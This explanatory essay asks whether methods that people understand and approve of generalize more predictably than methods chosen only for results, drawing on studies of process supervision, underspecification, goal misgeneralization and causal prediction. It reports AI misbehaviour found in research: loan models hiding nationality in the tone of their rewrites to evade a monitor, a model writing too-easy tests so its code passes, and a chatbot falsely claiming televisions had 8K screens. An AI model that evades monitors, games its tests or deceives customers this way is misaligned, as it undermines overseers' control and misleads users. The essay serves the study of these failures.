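# Whether methods people endorse generalize more predictably than methods that merely succeed

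## What the claim says

Some AI safety researchers hold that a method people understand and approve of will behave more predictably in unfamiliar conditions than one chosen only because it worked. They raise the point because AI developers can choose between the two. A developer can reward a language model for correct final answers or for steps that a person judges sensible. The two models may do about equally well on familiar problems but behave differently on new ones. Economists, weather forecasters and doctors face a similar choice whenever they use a method in conditions where nobody has tried it.

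For example, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which language models processed invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time. Models rewarded for the final result learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, which avoided the monitor's penalty. One rewrite described an English teacher's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh teacher's identical finances. These models scored higher than any model that ignored nationality could have. Other models, whose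 rewriting step earned credit only for satisfying the monitor, ignored nationality and scored lower. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the high-scoring models did far worse, and the others did as well as before.

Someone who had approved the rule "go by cash flow" could have predicted that this change would not affect a model following it, while someone who knew only the high scores could not have predicted what would happen. The researchers chose a change that targeted exactly the feature the high scorers relied on, so the experiment illustrates the claim but does not show how often it holds. It also complicates the claim, because anyone who had discovered that a model was going by nationality could have predicted its collapse just as confidently, though they would hardly have approved of the model.

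The claim is that *endorsed* methods are more predictable than *merely successful* ones once conditions change. A method is endorsed if people understand it and approve of it as a way of doing the task, whatever its results so far. It is merely successful if somebody selected it only for its good results and nobody judged how it works.

### How training selects a method

A developer usually starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text, then trains it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given examples, so it becomes more likely to produce text like them. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions without needing examples to copy, and training makes actions that earn a numerical reward more likely.

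The developer separately decides what to reward. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward for an answer as 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 if not. It defines the process reward as a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, in which each term scores one step given the problem and the steps before it. Outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever a program can check answers, as in mathematics and coding, but they don't show which steps led to the result. Process rewards give more feedback per attempt, but they are harder to collect, and a badly specified one is easier for the model to exploit.

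Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model either methods people endorse or methods that merely succeed. A model that imitates a teacher's worked solutions learns the teacher's steps. If another model wrote the solutions and a program kept those that ended in the right answer, the model being trained learns whatever steps led to that answer.

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks still rewards outcomes alone, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), and models can then rely on memorised patterns and surface cues. Such a cue is called a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. Nationality was a shortcut in the loan experiment. Faulty reasoning can also survive training, because an outcome reward gives full credit to any solution with the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*,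 by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), a model trained on final answers wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still solved a problem about face masks correctly. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, regard these false positives, right answers reached by faulty reasoning, as the main weakness of checking final answers, though they suspect that the existing mathematics dataset they used, MATH, exaggerates the weakness.

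*Reward hacking* is a different problem: earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model to write tests for a piece of code and then write the code, and they rewarded it when the code passed those tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, then wrote code that passed them but failed the better tests the researchers had held back.

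*Distribution shift* is a change between the conditions in which somebody selected a method and the conditions in which people use it. A method operates *in distribution* while conditions remain like those it met in training, and *out of distribution* once they do not. In distribution, a record of success is a good basis for prediction. Kalai argues in the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* that if a way of training AI does not fail across many simulated environments, there is a guarantee that with high probability it will not fail in further environments from the same distribution. This holds even if nobody understands how it works. But more trials under the old conditions do not extend the guarantee to new kinds of conditions, so any advantage that endorsed methods have would have to appear out of distribution.

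### The argument from missing outcomes

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun gave the best-known argument for endorsed methods in 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was a research organisation building an AI assistant for reviewing scientific literature. They argue that if people choose not to judge a method by its results, or have no results, the main thing left to examine is "whether it's structurally the right thing to do". This is enough for many tasks, because people know what work the task needs and how the parts fit together.

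The leading example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers and astronomers had no track record of similar telescopes, but they expected it to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules it was built from. Archaeologists dating the first stone tools are in a more extreme position, because they will never be able to check their answer against a later result. They infer the tools' age from the age of the surrounding sediment, which they estimate from minerals that preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time.

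The telescope is a good example of trust without outcome data for the whole system, but that trust still depends partly on outcome data for the parts. Engineers understand a module partly because they have tested it and others like it, and they reason from those results to how a new assembly will behave. The most defensible form of the idea may be that understanding lets people reuse evidence from familiar conditions in unfamiliar ones. This reasoning can fail if the parts interact in a way that nobody tested.

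Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for preferring process supervision in AI. The first is that some results, such as those of forecasts over decades, policy decisions and AI safety research, come too late or cost too much to train on. A developer who can only reward results will therefore end up with systems that are good at short tasks, such as holding a viewer's attention, and poor at long ones. The second is that any measurable goal is a stand-in that cannot fully separate what seems good from what is good, and a capable enough system will raise the measurement by corrupting the sensors or institutions behind it if that is easier.

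Neither reason is directly about how predictably a method behaves under distribution shift. A method can suit a task with no outcome data and still behave erratically when conditions change. A measure can also be gamed without any change in conditions. Farquhar and colleagues stress that reward hacking comes from a badly specified reward and can happen even when a system generalizes perfectly. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users may flatter them on every subject and in every country, which is bad behaviour but quite easy to predict. The claim about generalization therefore needs its own evidence.

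Others took that step when discussing the proposal. A reader commenting on Ought's post wrote that a system trained only for an outcome, without insight into the process behind it, may not behave as desired out of distribution. Holden Karnofsky, who has written on how companies might align advanced AI, offered a version that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, records in a footnote to *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). An AI may learn to pursue a proxy that matches the intended reward in training but not elsewhere, and Karnofsky suggested that process supervision might make this less of a danger. Byrnes thought this possible, but expected such proxies to form under process supervision too. To predict what an auditor will approve, an AI has to anticipate the long-run effects of its actions, and it could come to care about those effects for their own sake.

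Another reader of the Ought post argued the opposite. This reader expected to predict a machine-learning system's failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code, if told what outcome the system was optimized for and in what environment. The objection is serious because a large system of individually sensible parts can be harder to predict than an opaque one with a simple, known target. People may understand every line of a program without understanding the program as a whole.

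### What counts as endorsement

The word "endorse" comes from usage in the field. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) recommends process supervision partly because it trains a model to produce reasoning that is "endorsed by humans". That phrase combines several things that can occur separately.

Understanding a method is different from approving of it. A bank regulator may understand exactly how a lender uses nationality and still forbid it, while a patient may approve of a treatment on a doctor's word without knowing how it works. Understanding helps prediction fairly directly, because a person who knows what a method responds to can consider what it will do when that thing changes. Approval without understanding has to help less directly, perhaps because the methods people find acceptable tend to rest on causes that persist. Evidence that understanding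 helps prediction is therefore not necessarily evidence that approval does, or the reverse.

Whether people endorse a decision can also depend on when they judge it. Ought gives the example of an AI that advises a business. A developer could train the adviser towards decisions that look good in hindsight, once the returns are in, or towards decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand. *Foresight approval* is a person's judgement of an action before its results are known. It can differ sharply from judgement in hindsight, as it did in the 2016 Go match between the AI system AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant after the game had ended. Judged by foresight, the move succeeded without endorsement, even though everyone endorsed it in hindsight.

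If an overseer can wait for results before approving an action, approval starts to become a measure of success. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for an overseer to judge an action. At the cautious end, the overseer predicts whether the action would help, without seeing what the AI does next. Further along, the overseer plays the task out in a simulator and looks at what happened. At the far end, the overseer lets the whole task run in the real world and approves according to the final reward, which is ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning with a person in the loop. The researchers tried an intermediate version on the loan task, scoring each rewritten application by the decision that a fixed copy of a model then made from it, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

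Some evidence points the other way. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings given straight after the conversation, which depend on the customer's guess about how the purchase will turn out. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did. Chatbots trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome told the truth about the screens, and the value of the purchases rose. A language model simulated the customers during training, but ratings given after the outcome also did better in a later study with human participants.

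These results conflict less than they seem to, because in both cases the judge relied on something that the AI under training could influence. The loan model influenced what happened after its step and the chatbot influenced what the customer expected, which made judgements based on results and on foresight, respectively, unreliable. Foresight approval is still the better form of endorsement for testing the claim about generalization, because if approval already takes the results into account, we cannot tell what it adds to them.

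The claim is also ambiguous about what exactly people approve. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes imagines asking an AI for a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks, prints a first step (list the technical approaches and what their parts cost), thinks again, prints the next step, and so on, while people rate a sample of the printouts. Each printout is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw, even though the series looks like a process, so Byrnes calls the label "process-based" "almost a shell game". The same doubt applies to a *reasoning trace*, the steps a language model writes before its answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that these steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

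Ought's proposal partly addresses this problem by limiting how much computation happens between one readable step and the next, which leaves less room for the description to differ from the method. Byrnes accepts that this would ease the worry about dangerous plans but doubts that an AI under such limits could do much useful work. When a lot of computation happens between readable steps, people have approved a description of the method, and their approval supports a prediction about new conditions only as far as that description is accurate.

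### Comparing methods with equal records

A method can be both endorsed and successful. For example, teachers can explain why each step of school long multiplication is there, and the method also gives the right answer. A fair test of whether endorsement matters would compare how two methods behave when conditions change, where both have done equally well on the same trials but people understand and approve of only one. If the endorsed method also had a better record, that record might explain any difference.

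Such pairs are uncommon in practice. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model restricted to plans an overseer can see the point of will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one free to pursue reward by any route. The restricted model would find it hard to learn a move like AlphaGo's. In the loan experiment, too, the models that ignored nationality started from a lower score, so their scores had less room to fall. In other cases the endorsed method scores higher. OpenAI compared two systems for picking the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem, and the one trained on approved steps picked more solutions with correct answers than the one trained on final answers. If the system trained on steps also held up better on unfamiliar problems, the cause might be endorsement, or it might just be that the system was better overall.

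Comparing endorsed methods with merely successful ones can mislead in either direction if past success isn't held equal. An apparent benefit of endorsement may be an effect of competence. Lower performance may also obscure a real benefit of endorsement, if people accepted that lower performance to get the benefit.

### Three senses of "predictable"

People who call a method predictable may mean that it makes few errors on average in new settings, that its error rate varies little from one setting to another, or that a person can say beforehand where it will fail. Short names for these are *average accuracy*, *steadiness* and *foreseeability*. An invented example keeps them apart. Two methods, A and B, go into five settings that neither has met before, with these error rates:

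| Setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 42% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |

The two methods have the same average error rate, since B's is (4 × 2 + 42) / 5 = 10 percent. A study that reported only the average would show no difference between them. But A is much steadier. Its error rate is the same in all five settings, while B's has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A hospital that didn't know which of the five settings it would be in would have good reason to choose A.

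The table doesn't show how foreseeable each method's errors were, because that depends on what somebody knew before the trials. Let e(s) be a method's error rate in setting s, and f(s) the rate a person forecast for that setting in advance. The closer f(s) is to e(s), the more foreseeable the method. Suppose the person knows only that each method errs 10% of the time on average, and forecasts 10% everywhere. The forecast is exactly right for A. For B it misses by 8 points in four settings and by 32 in the fifth, a root-mean-square miss of 16 points, which is the same as the standard deviation. The two are always equal when the person knows a method's average and nothing about where it fails. A steady method is therefore easy to foresee without any understanding of it, provided that one knows its average in the new conditions.

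Understanding a method becomes useful when its error varies between settings. Suppose B relies on a cue that is absent from the fifth setting, and someone who has studied B knows this. That person can predict the failure and use B in the first four settings and A in the fifth, which lowers the average error to (4 × 2 + 10) / 5 = 3.6%, well below that of either method alone. Someone who had only seen B succeed would have used it in the fifth setting too, with an error of 42%.

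In its most distinctive form, the claim is about how well people can predict a method's behaviour, not how good that behaviour is. Researchers measure this least often because it requires a forecast written down before the trial, such as the interval economic forecasters publish around a figure, whereas average accuracy and steadiness can be measured from the results alone.

Which method is more predictable can also depend on whether we are predicting overall error rates or individual failures. A's error rate is the same in every setting, but nobody may be able to tell which tenth of the cases within a setting it will get wrong. If A were a diagnostic test, a doctor could know its error rate and still not know which patients to retest. Most of B's failures occur in one setting, so telling people not to use it there would prevent them.

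## What human approval adds to a record of success

A developer often has to choose between methods that did equally well in training without knowing how each will do somewhere new. The case for endorsed methods is that people's approval helps with this choice. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many different methods can fit the same training record and still behave differently in other conditions.
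2. The record alone therefore doesn't show which of them to use in those conditions.
3. People know things about the new conditions that the record lacks.
4. When people approve or reject a method, their verdict passes some of this knowledge on.
5. So someone who knows which methods people approved should forecast behaviour in new conditions better than someone who knows only the record.

Researchers have tested premises 1 and 2 on thousands of models. There is much less evidence for premises 3 and 4, which are about people.

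### Methods that tie in training

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same conditions as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem in image recognition, medicine and language processing, and its simplest example is an epidemic.

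The standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days D they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.5 and D = 2.5 give a growth rate of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 per day, and so do β = 0.2 and D = 10, since 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Infections double about every seven days in both cases. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is about 2% for the first pair and about 15% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair that training returned depended on an arbitrary starting value for D.

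Larger models show the same problem. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

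The 56-point fall shared by all the copies is much larger than the differences between them, though. Anyone who had tested one copy on pixelated photographs could have predicted the others' accuracy fairly well. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. But two copies gave different answers on about 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, partly because they made more errors on ObjectNet.

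Models with similar test scores sometimes differ in ways that people would care about. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The researchers also measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men, and compared this with the real share of women in those professions. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied much more than others on a gender stereotype, and nobody could tell which from their test scores.

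An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. When they let it pass through the wall there, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it wasn't heading for the wall either.

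The agent still collected some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a program that only moved right got it in 55.5%. A developer who saw only the trained agent's score might have thought it was looking for the coin and often failing.

Langosco and colleagues created the tie deliberately by fixing the coin's position, so their experiment doesn't show how often such ties arise in practice. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. Developers can therefore sometimes add more varied cases to the record instead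 of asking people to approve a method. But they have to know which feature to vary, so this also depends on people's knowledge of what might change.

### When the training record is enough

A training record is often more informative than these examples suggest. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks, and compared their accuracy in and out of distribution. For many kinds of distribution shift, the models fell almost exactly on a line:

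Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in training conditions) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a = 0.7 and b = 0, for example, a model with 95% accuracy in training conditions will have about 87.5% in the new ones, and a model with 80% will have about 72%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models when they were tested on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, and on a new test set that researchers built in the same way. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, but only 54% for wildlife cameras in new places, among models without earlier training on other pictures.

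This is a difficulty for premise 2, because someone who knows the line can forecast a model's accuracy in new conditions without knowing anything about how the model works, even though that accuracy may be much lower than before. But finding the line generally requires results from other models in the new conditions, which a developer facing something entirely new won't have.

Miller and colleagues' results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues because the two groups compared different sets of models. A line can fit models with accuracies from 20% to 95% very well even if training accuracy can't distinguish among fifty models that all score 76%. The claim about endorsement concerns methods with equal records, so the relevant measure is how much their later results differ. Such methods had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but not on Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue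 images from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used in training ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital.

They also offered a theory of when the line should hold. In their simplest case, a model has to tell apart two clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and the new conditions shift the clouds in a random direction. When d is large, that direction is almost certain to be nearly unrelated to whatever the model relies on, so departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The result no longer holds if someone chooses the direction knowing what the models rely on, which is how the designers of the CoinRun and loan experiments chose their changes. The line may be a better guide to changes unrelated to a model's shortcuts.

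A better record sometimes goes with worse performance in new conditions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to the breast-tissue images. They retrained the last layer of existing networks thousands of times, with a method that pushed the copies to rely on different features. Beyond a certain point, the better a model did at the training hospitals, the worse it did at the new one. They found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets. They think earlier studies missed such patterns because those studies compared models that were too alike. Where the pattern was inverse, a developer who picked the model with the best training score would have passed over models that did better in the new conditions.

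Imperfect labels can produce the same reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models to read handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the right answer. When some labels were wrong and the models trained long enough to fit them, the models that were more accurate in training conditions were less accurate once colour became a less reliable guide. With clean labels or shorter training, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do.

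The choice of tests may also make the record look more useful than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) examined leading tests of performance under distribution shift and concluded that most don't change shortcuts in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. Averages can hide failures too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which the relation reversed, and found some that contained more than half of the test set. A search for reversals is likely to find some, so the size of the groups alone could mislead, but the examples within each group also shared recognisable features.

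Automatic forecasting has the same weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared algorithms that predict how accurate a model will be in new conditions. The algorithms failed on datasets where groups within the data carried strong shortcuts. On groups without strong shortcuts, five of the algorithms did reasonably well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between predicted and actual performance.

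Premise 2 is too strong as a general statement, because a record of success often helps people choose. The premise holds best when a method relies on a shortcut that fails under new conditions. Approval adds the most in those cases, if people can recognise the shortcut.

### What people know that the record lacks

Outside knowledge can decide between epidemic models that fit the case counts equally well. The counts can't separate β from D, but doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious, and surveys can show how often people meet. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use this kind of knowledge in models that inform policy. If patients are known to recover in three days, nobody needs to wait for the peak to reject a forecast that assumes they stay infectious for ten.

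Armstrong and colleagues tested a small version of the same idea in CoinRun. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared the old levels with new ones, where it received no reward, and guessed that the goal was either to reach the right-hand end or to reach the coin. A person looked at one picture for each guess and picked the coin. After further training towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued an average of the two goals, without any human choice, got it in 65.4%, and the ordinary agent got it in 59.1%, so the human choice accounted for about half of the improvement. The person approved a goal rather than a way of reaching it, but the choice supplied information missing from the training record.

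Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to use such judgements throughout training. Beth Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* with the example of a system that learns to recognise dog breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are standing on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: that a husky is a big fluffy dog resembling a wolf, and that any picture whose bottom half is mostly white shows a husky. A neural network might learn either. People would find the second rule absurd, even if they had never seen a husky, because they know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on where it is standing.

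Imitative generalization tries to make the system prefer the rule that people would prefer. The developer searches for a set of instructions, z, that gives the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The first term, the *human prior*, measures how plausible people find the instructions z before they see the labelled data. The second term measures how well the instructions fit those data. It is the sum, over all labelled photographs x, of the log probability that someone following z would give to the correct label y. People can't rate every possible z, so the developer trains one model to predict their plausibility ratings and another to predict the labels they would choose when following z.

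Suppose that both husky rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, with a total of −20 for the second term. People give the rule about wolf-like dogs a prior probability of 1 in 100, and the rule about white pixels 1 in a million. The natural logarithms are −4.6 and −13.8, so the rules score −24.6 and −33.8, and the search chooses the rule about wolf-like dogs. It would choose the rule about white pixels, despite the prior, if that rule's second term were more than 9.2 higher than the other's. The human prior matters most when the rules fit the training record about equally well, as premise 1 describes.

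People then use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, and the developer trains a final model on those labels to predict how people would label the rest. Because the sample comes from the new photographs, this model never has to work out of distribution, and people have already decided how to generalize from huskies on snow to huskies on grass.

A commenter on Barnes's post asked how imitative generalization differed from rewarding a system for good predictions and penalising explanations that sounded fishy. The reply was that such a system's explanation might not match the reasoning behind its predictions. In imitative generalization, people make the predictions themselves using z, so z can score well only if it contains what they need to predict well. That avoids some of the problems with reasoning traces, at least while z is short enough for people to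 use.

### When a method is too large to judge

Instructions containing everything a large model had learned might fill a library, whereas a rule about huskies fits in a sentence. *Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses whether people could estimate the plausibility of such long instructions. If z is a list of statements, its prior is the probability that all of them are true. For 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% certain, this is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If any statement is certainly false, the prior is zero. The search can still use tiny probabilities, because it only has to compare one z with another. The harder problem is that the statements will depend on each other in ways nobody can follow.

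Judging a few statements at a time and combining the results can fail, as an example with a four-sided die shows. Suppose the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two of them are both true a quarter of the time, when the roll is 1, and so are all three. If "1 or 4" is replaced with "2 or 3", any two statements are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. Checking every pair would therefore reveal no difference between the lists. Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah, who worked on this problem, thought that progress would require knowing when such partial checks mislead.

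Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in the discussion of *Imitative Generalisation*. He argued that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities to even fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. One reply was that scientists rely on priors too, because endless theories fit any set of data and scientists prefer the simple and elegant ones. That is a good reason to think some prior is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that people's priors are accurate about conditions they have never met.

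Christiano later came to think z would have to resemble the neural network's own structure. Barnes describes a version in which z is a network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this part detects ears". But someone could attach the note "detects huskies" to a part that detects snow, and the network would fit the training photographs just as well. People would catch the error only if they could see that ears, fur and tail had no effect on that part. Barnes has said in an interview that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work, although the general direction seemed right.

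People may therefore know what matters in the new conditions and still be unable to use that knowledge to judge a method. In the ResNet-50 experiment, everyone knows that a pixelated cat is still a cat, but no one could tell by looking at fifty networks with different random seeds which would classify pixelated images best.

Even a choice that experts accept may carry little information about new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data on British people. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that researchers group them and use one from each group. Predictors that used different variants from these groups did about equally well on British people, but their ranking there correlated only 0.135 with their ranking on people the researchers classed as non-British. A standard procedure for choosing the variants did slightly better than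 random choice on the British data and no better on the non-British data. Geneticists had reasons to use the procedure, but those reasons weren't based on knowledge of which variants would work elsewhere. Premise 4 requires approval based on knowledge of what will change, perhaps knowledge of which features cause the outcome.

### How much approval is worth

The value of approval depends on how much more often people approve good methods than bad ones. Suppose that 100 methods pass training, and half of them are *robust*, meaning they still work in the new conditions, while the other half are *brittle*, meaning they don't. If people approve 80% of the robust methods and 20% of the brittle ones, they approve 40 robust methods and 10 brittle ones. An approved method then has an 80% chance of being robust, compared with 50% for all methods that passed training.

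If people approve 70% of the brittle methods instead, they approve 40 robust and 35 brittle ones. The probability is then 40/75, or about 53%, so their approval has added very little. If they approve both kinds at the same rate, it stays at 50%. In general,

odds of robustness after approval = odds before × (approval rate for robust methods ÷ approval rate for brittle methods)

Approval from a strict judge who approves 8% of robust methods and 2% of brittle ones is as informative as approval from one who approves 80% and 20%. People's prior beliefs also matter a great deal, as the table shows. In every row, people approve 80% of robust methods.

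| Approval rate for brittle methods | Approved method is robust, if half were robust beforehand | Approved method is robust, if one in ten was robust beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 31% |
| 70% | 53% | 11% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% |

The approval rates for robust and brittle methods must cover only those that have already passed training, which makes a large difference between the rates harder to achieve. Training has removed the methods that obviously don't work, and people would have rejected most of those. Judges who look only at the scores add nothing, because robust and brittle methods with equal records have the same scores. If developers train a model to win approval, it may learn to make brittle methods look acceptable, which brings the two rates closer together.

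This calculation gives a method's reliability, the chance that it keeps working. Approval can raise reliability while lowering predictability, which is how often someone can correctly forecast whether the method will work. Suppose only one method in ten is robust, as in the last column of the table. Someone who knows only that a method succeeded in training can forecast that it will fail in the new conditions and be right 90% of the time. If people approve 80% of robust methods and 20% of brittle ones, an approved method has a 31% chance of being robust. Failure is still the best forecast for an approved method, but that forecast is right only 69% of the time.

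Premise 5 holds in this example only if a forecast is a probability rather than a plain yes or no. People reject 74 of the 100 methods, and 72 of those are brittle. Failure is still the best guess for every method, approved or rejected, and that guess is right for 90 of the 100, as it was before anyone gave an opinion. But knowing people's opinions lets a forecaster put the chance of robustness at 31% for approved methods and 3% for rejected ones, instead of 10% for all of them, and those probabilities are more accurate. This doesn't establish that endorsed methods are more predictable than merely successful ones.

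The argument supports that claim only if we also assume that people who approve a method understand it well enough to predict what it will do in the new conditions, including where it will fail. Approval alone can't convey all of that. Such understanding also helps just as much with methods that nobody would approve, such as the loan model that went by nationality. Anyone who knew that the CoinRun agent always ran to the right could have predicted where it would go when the coin moved.

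## Choosing the causes and features that people judge relevant

Knowledge of causes has the strongest theory behind it among the kinds of knowledge that could make people's approval informative about new conditions. A predictor that uses only the causes of an outcome stays valid when other things change, as long as those causes still produce the outcome in the same way. People who could identify the causes could therefore choose a predictor whose error they would know in advance, even in untried conditions.

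### Why causes can be more reliable

Heavy rain raises a river, and the high water switches on a warning light. A forecaster could predict the river's height from the rain or from the light. If someone disconnects the light, forecasts that use it fail, but forecasts that use the rain are as good as before. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) describe the general rule in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*: given all the direct causes of a target, the probability of each value of the target stays the same when someone interferes with any variable except the target. Economists have discussed this property since the 1940s under the name *autonomy*.

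Applying the rule takes a lot of causal knowledge. If a list of causes leaves out a direct cause or replaces one with an indirect cause, its predictions may fail when conditions change. The rule also requires that the way the causes produce the target stay the same. In most of their work, Peters and colleagues also assume that there is no hidden *confounder*, an unmeasured factor that influences both the target and the features used to predict it.

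An algorithm, rather than a person, can sometimes find the causes. Peters and colleagues propose one that needs data from several settings. It looks for every set of features that predicts the target in the same way in every setting, then returns only the features common to all those sets. The method is deliberately cautious and may return nothing if the settings don't differ enough.

### A worked example

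Let Y be the severity of an infection, X the patient's exposure to the germ and Z the patient's temperature, all on scales that average zero. Exposure causes illness, and illness causes fever:

Y = X + N

Z = Y + M

Here N is everything else that affects severity, and M is everything else that affects the temperature reading. X and N have variance 1, M has variance 0.25, and all three are independent.

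A predictor that uses only exposure forecasts that Y will equal X. It misses by N, so its average squared error is 1. Temperature predicts severity better because it differs from severity only by M, whose variance is a quarter of N's. The best predictor that uses both is therefore 0.2X + 0.8Z, which gives temperature four times the weight of exposure. It misses by 0.2N − 0.8M, so its average squared error is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2.

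Now suppose that the hospital starts giving the sickest patients a drug that lowers their temperature so much that Z = −Y + M. The predictor that uses both features misses by 1.6X + 1.8N − 0.8M, so its squared error rises to 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96. The causal predictor, which uses exposure alone, still has an error of 1. If the hospital instead only buys worse thermometers, so that the variance of M rises from 0.25 to 1, the error with both features is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. That is more than three times its error in training but still lower than the causal predictor's. The causal predictor does better only if the variance of M exceeds 1.5, six times its original value.

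The table gives the squared errors after these changes and some others.

| What changes | Exposure alone | Exposure and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.2 |
| Thermometers get worse (variance of M rises to 1) | 1 | 0.68 |
| Temperature rises half as much with severity | 1 | 0.68 |
| Temperature no longer depends on severity | 1 | 1.8 |
| Temperature falls with severity | 1 | 5.96 |
| A more dangerous strain arrives (N averages 2) | 5 | 0.36 |

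One of the assumptions fails in the last row. The new strain makes people sicker at the same exposure, so predictions from exposure alone badly underestimate how ill they are. Most of the difference shows up in their temperature.

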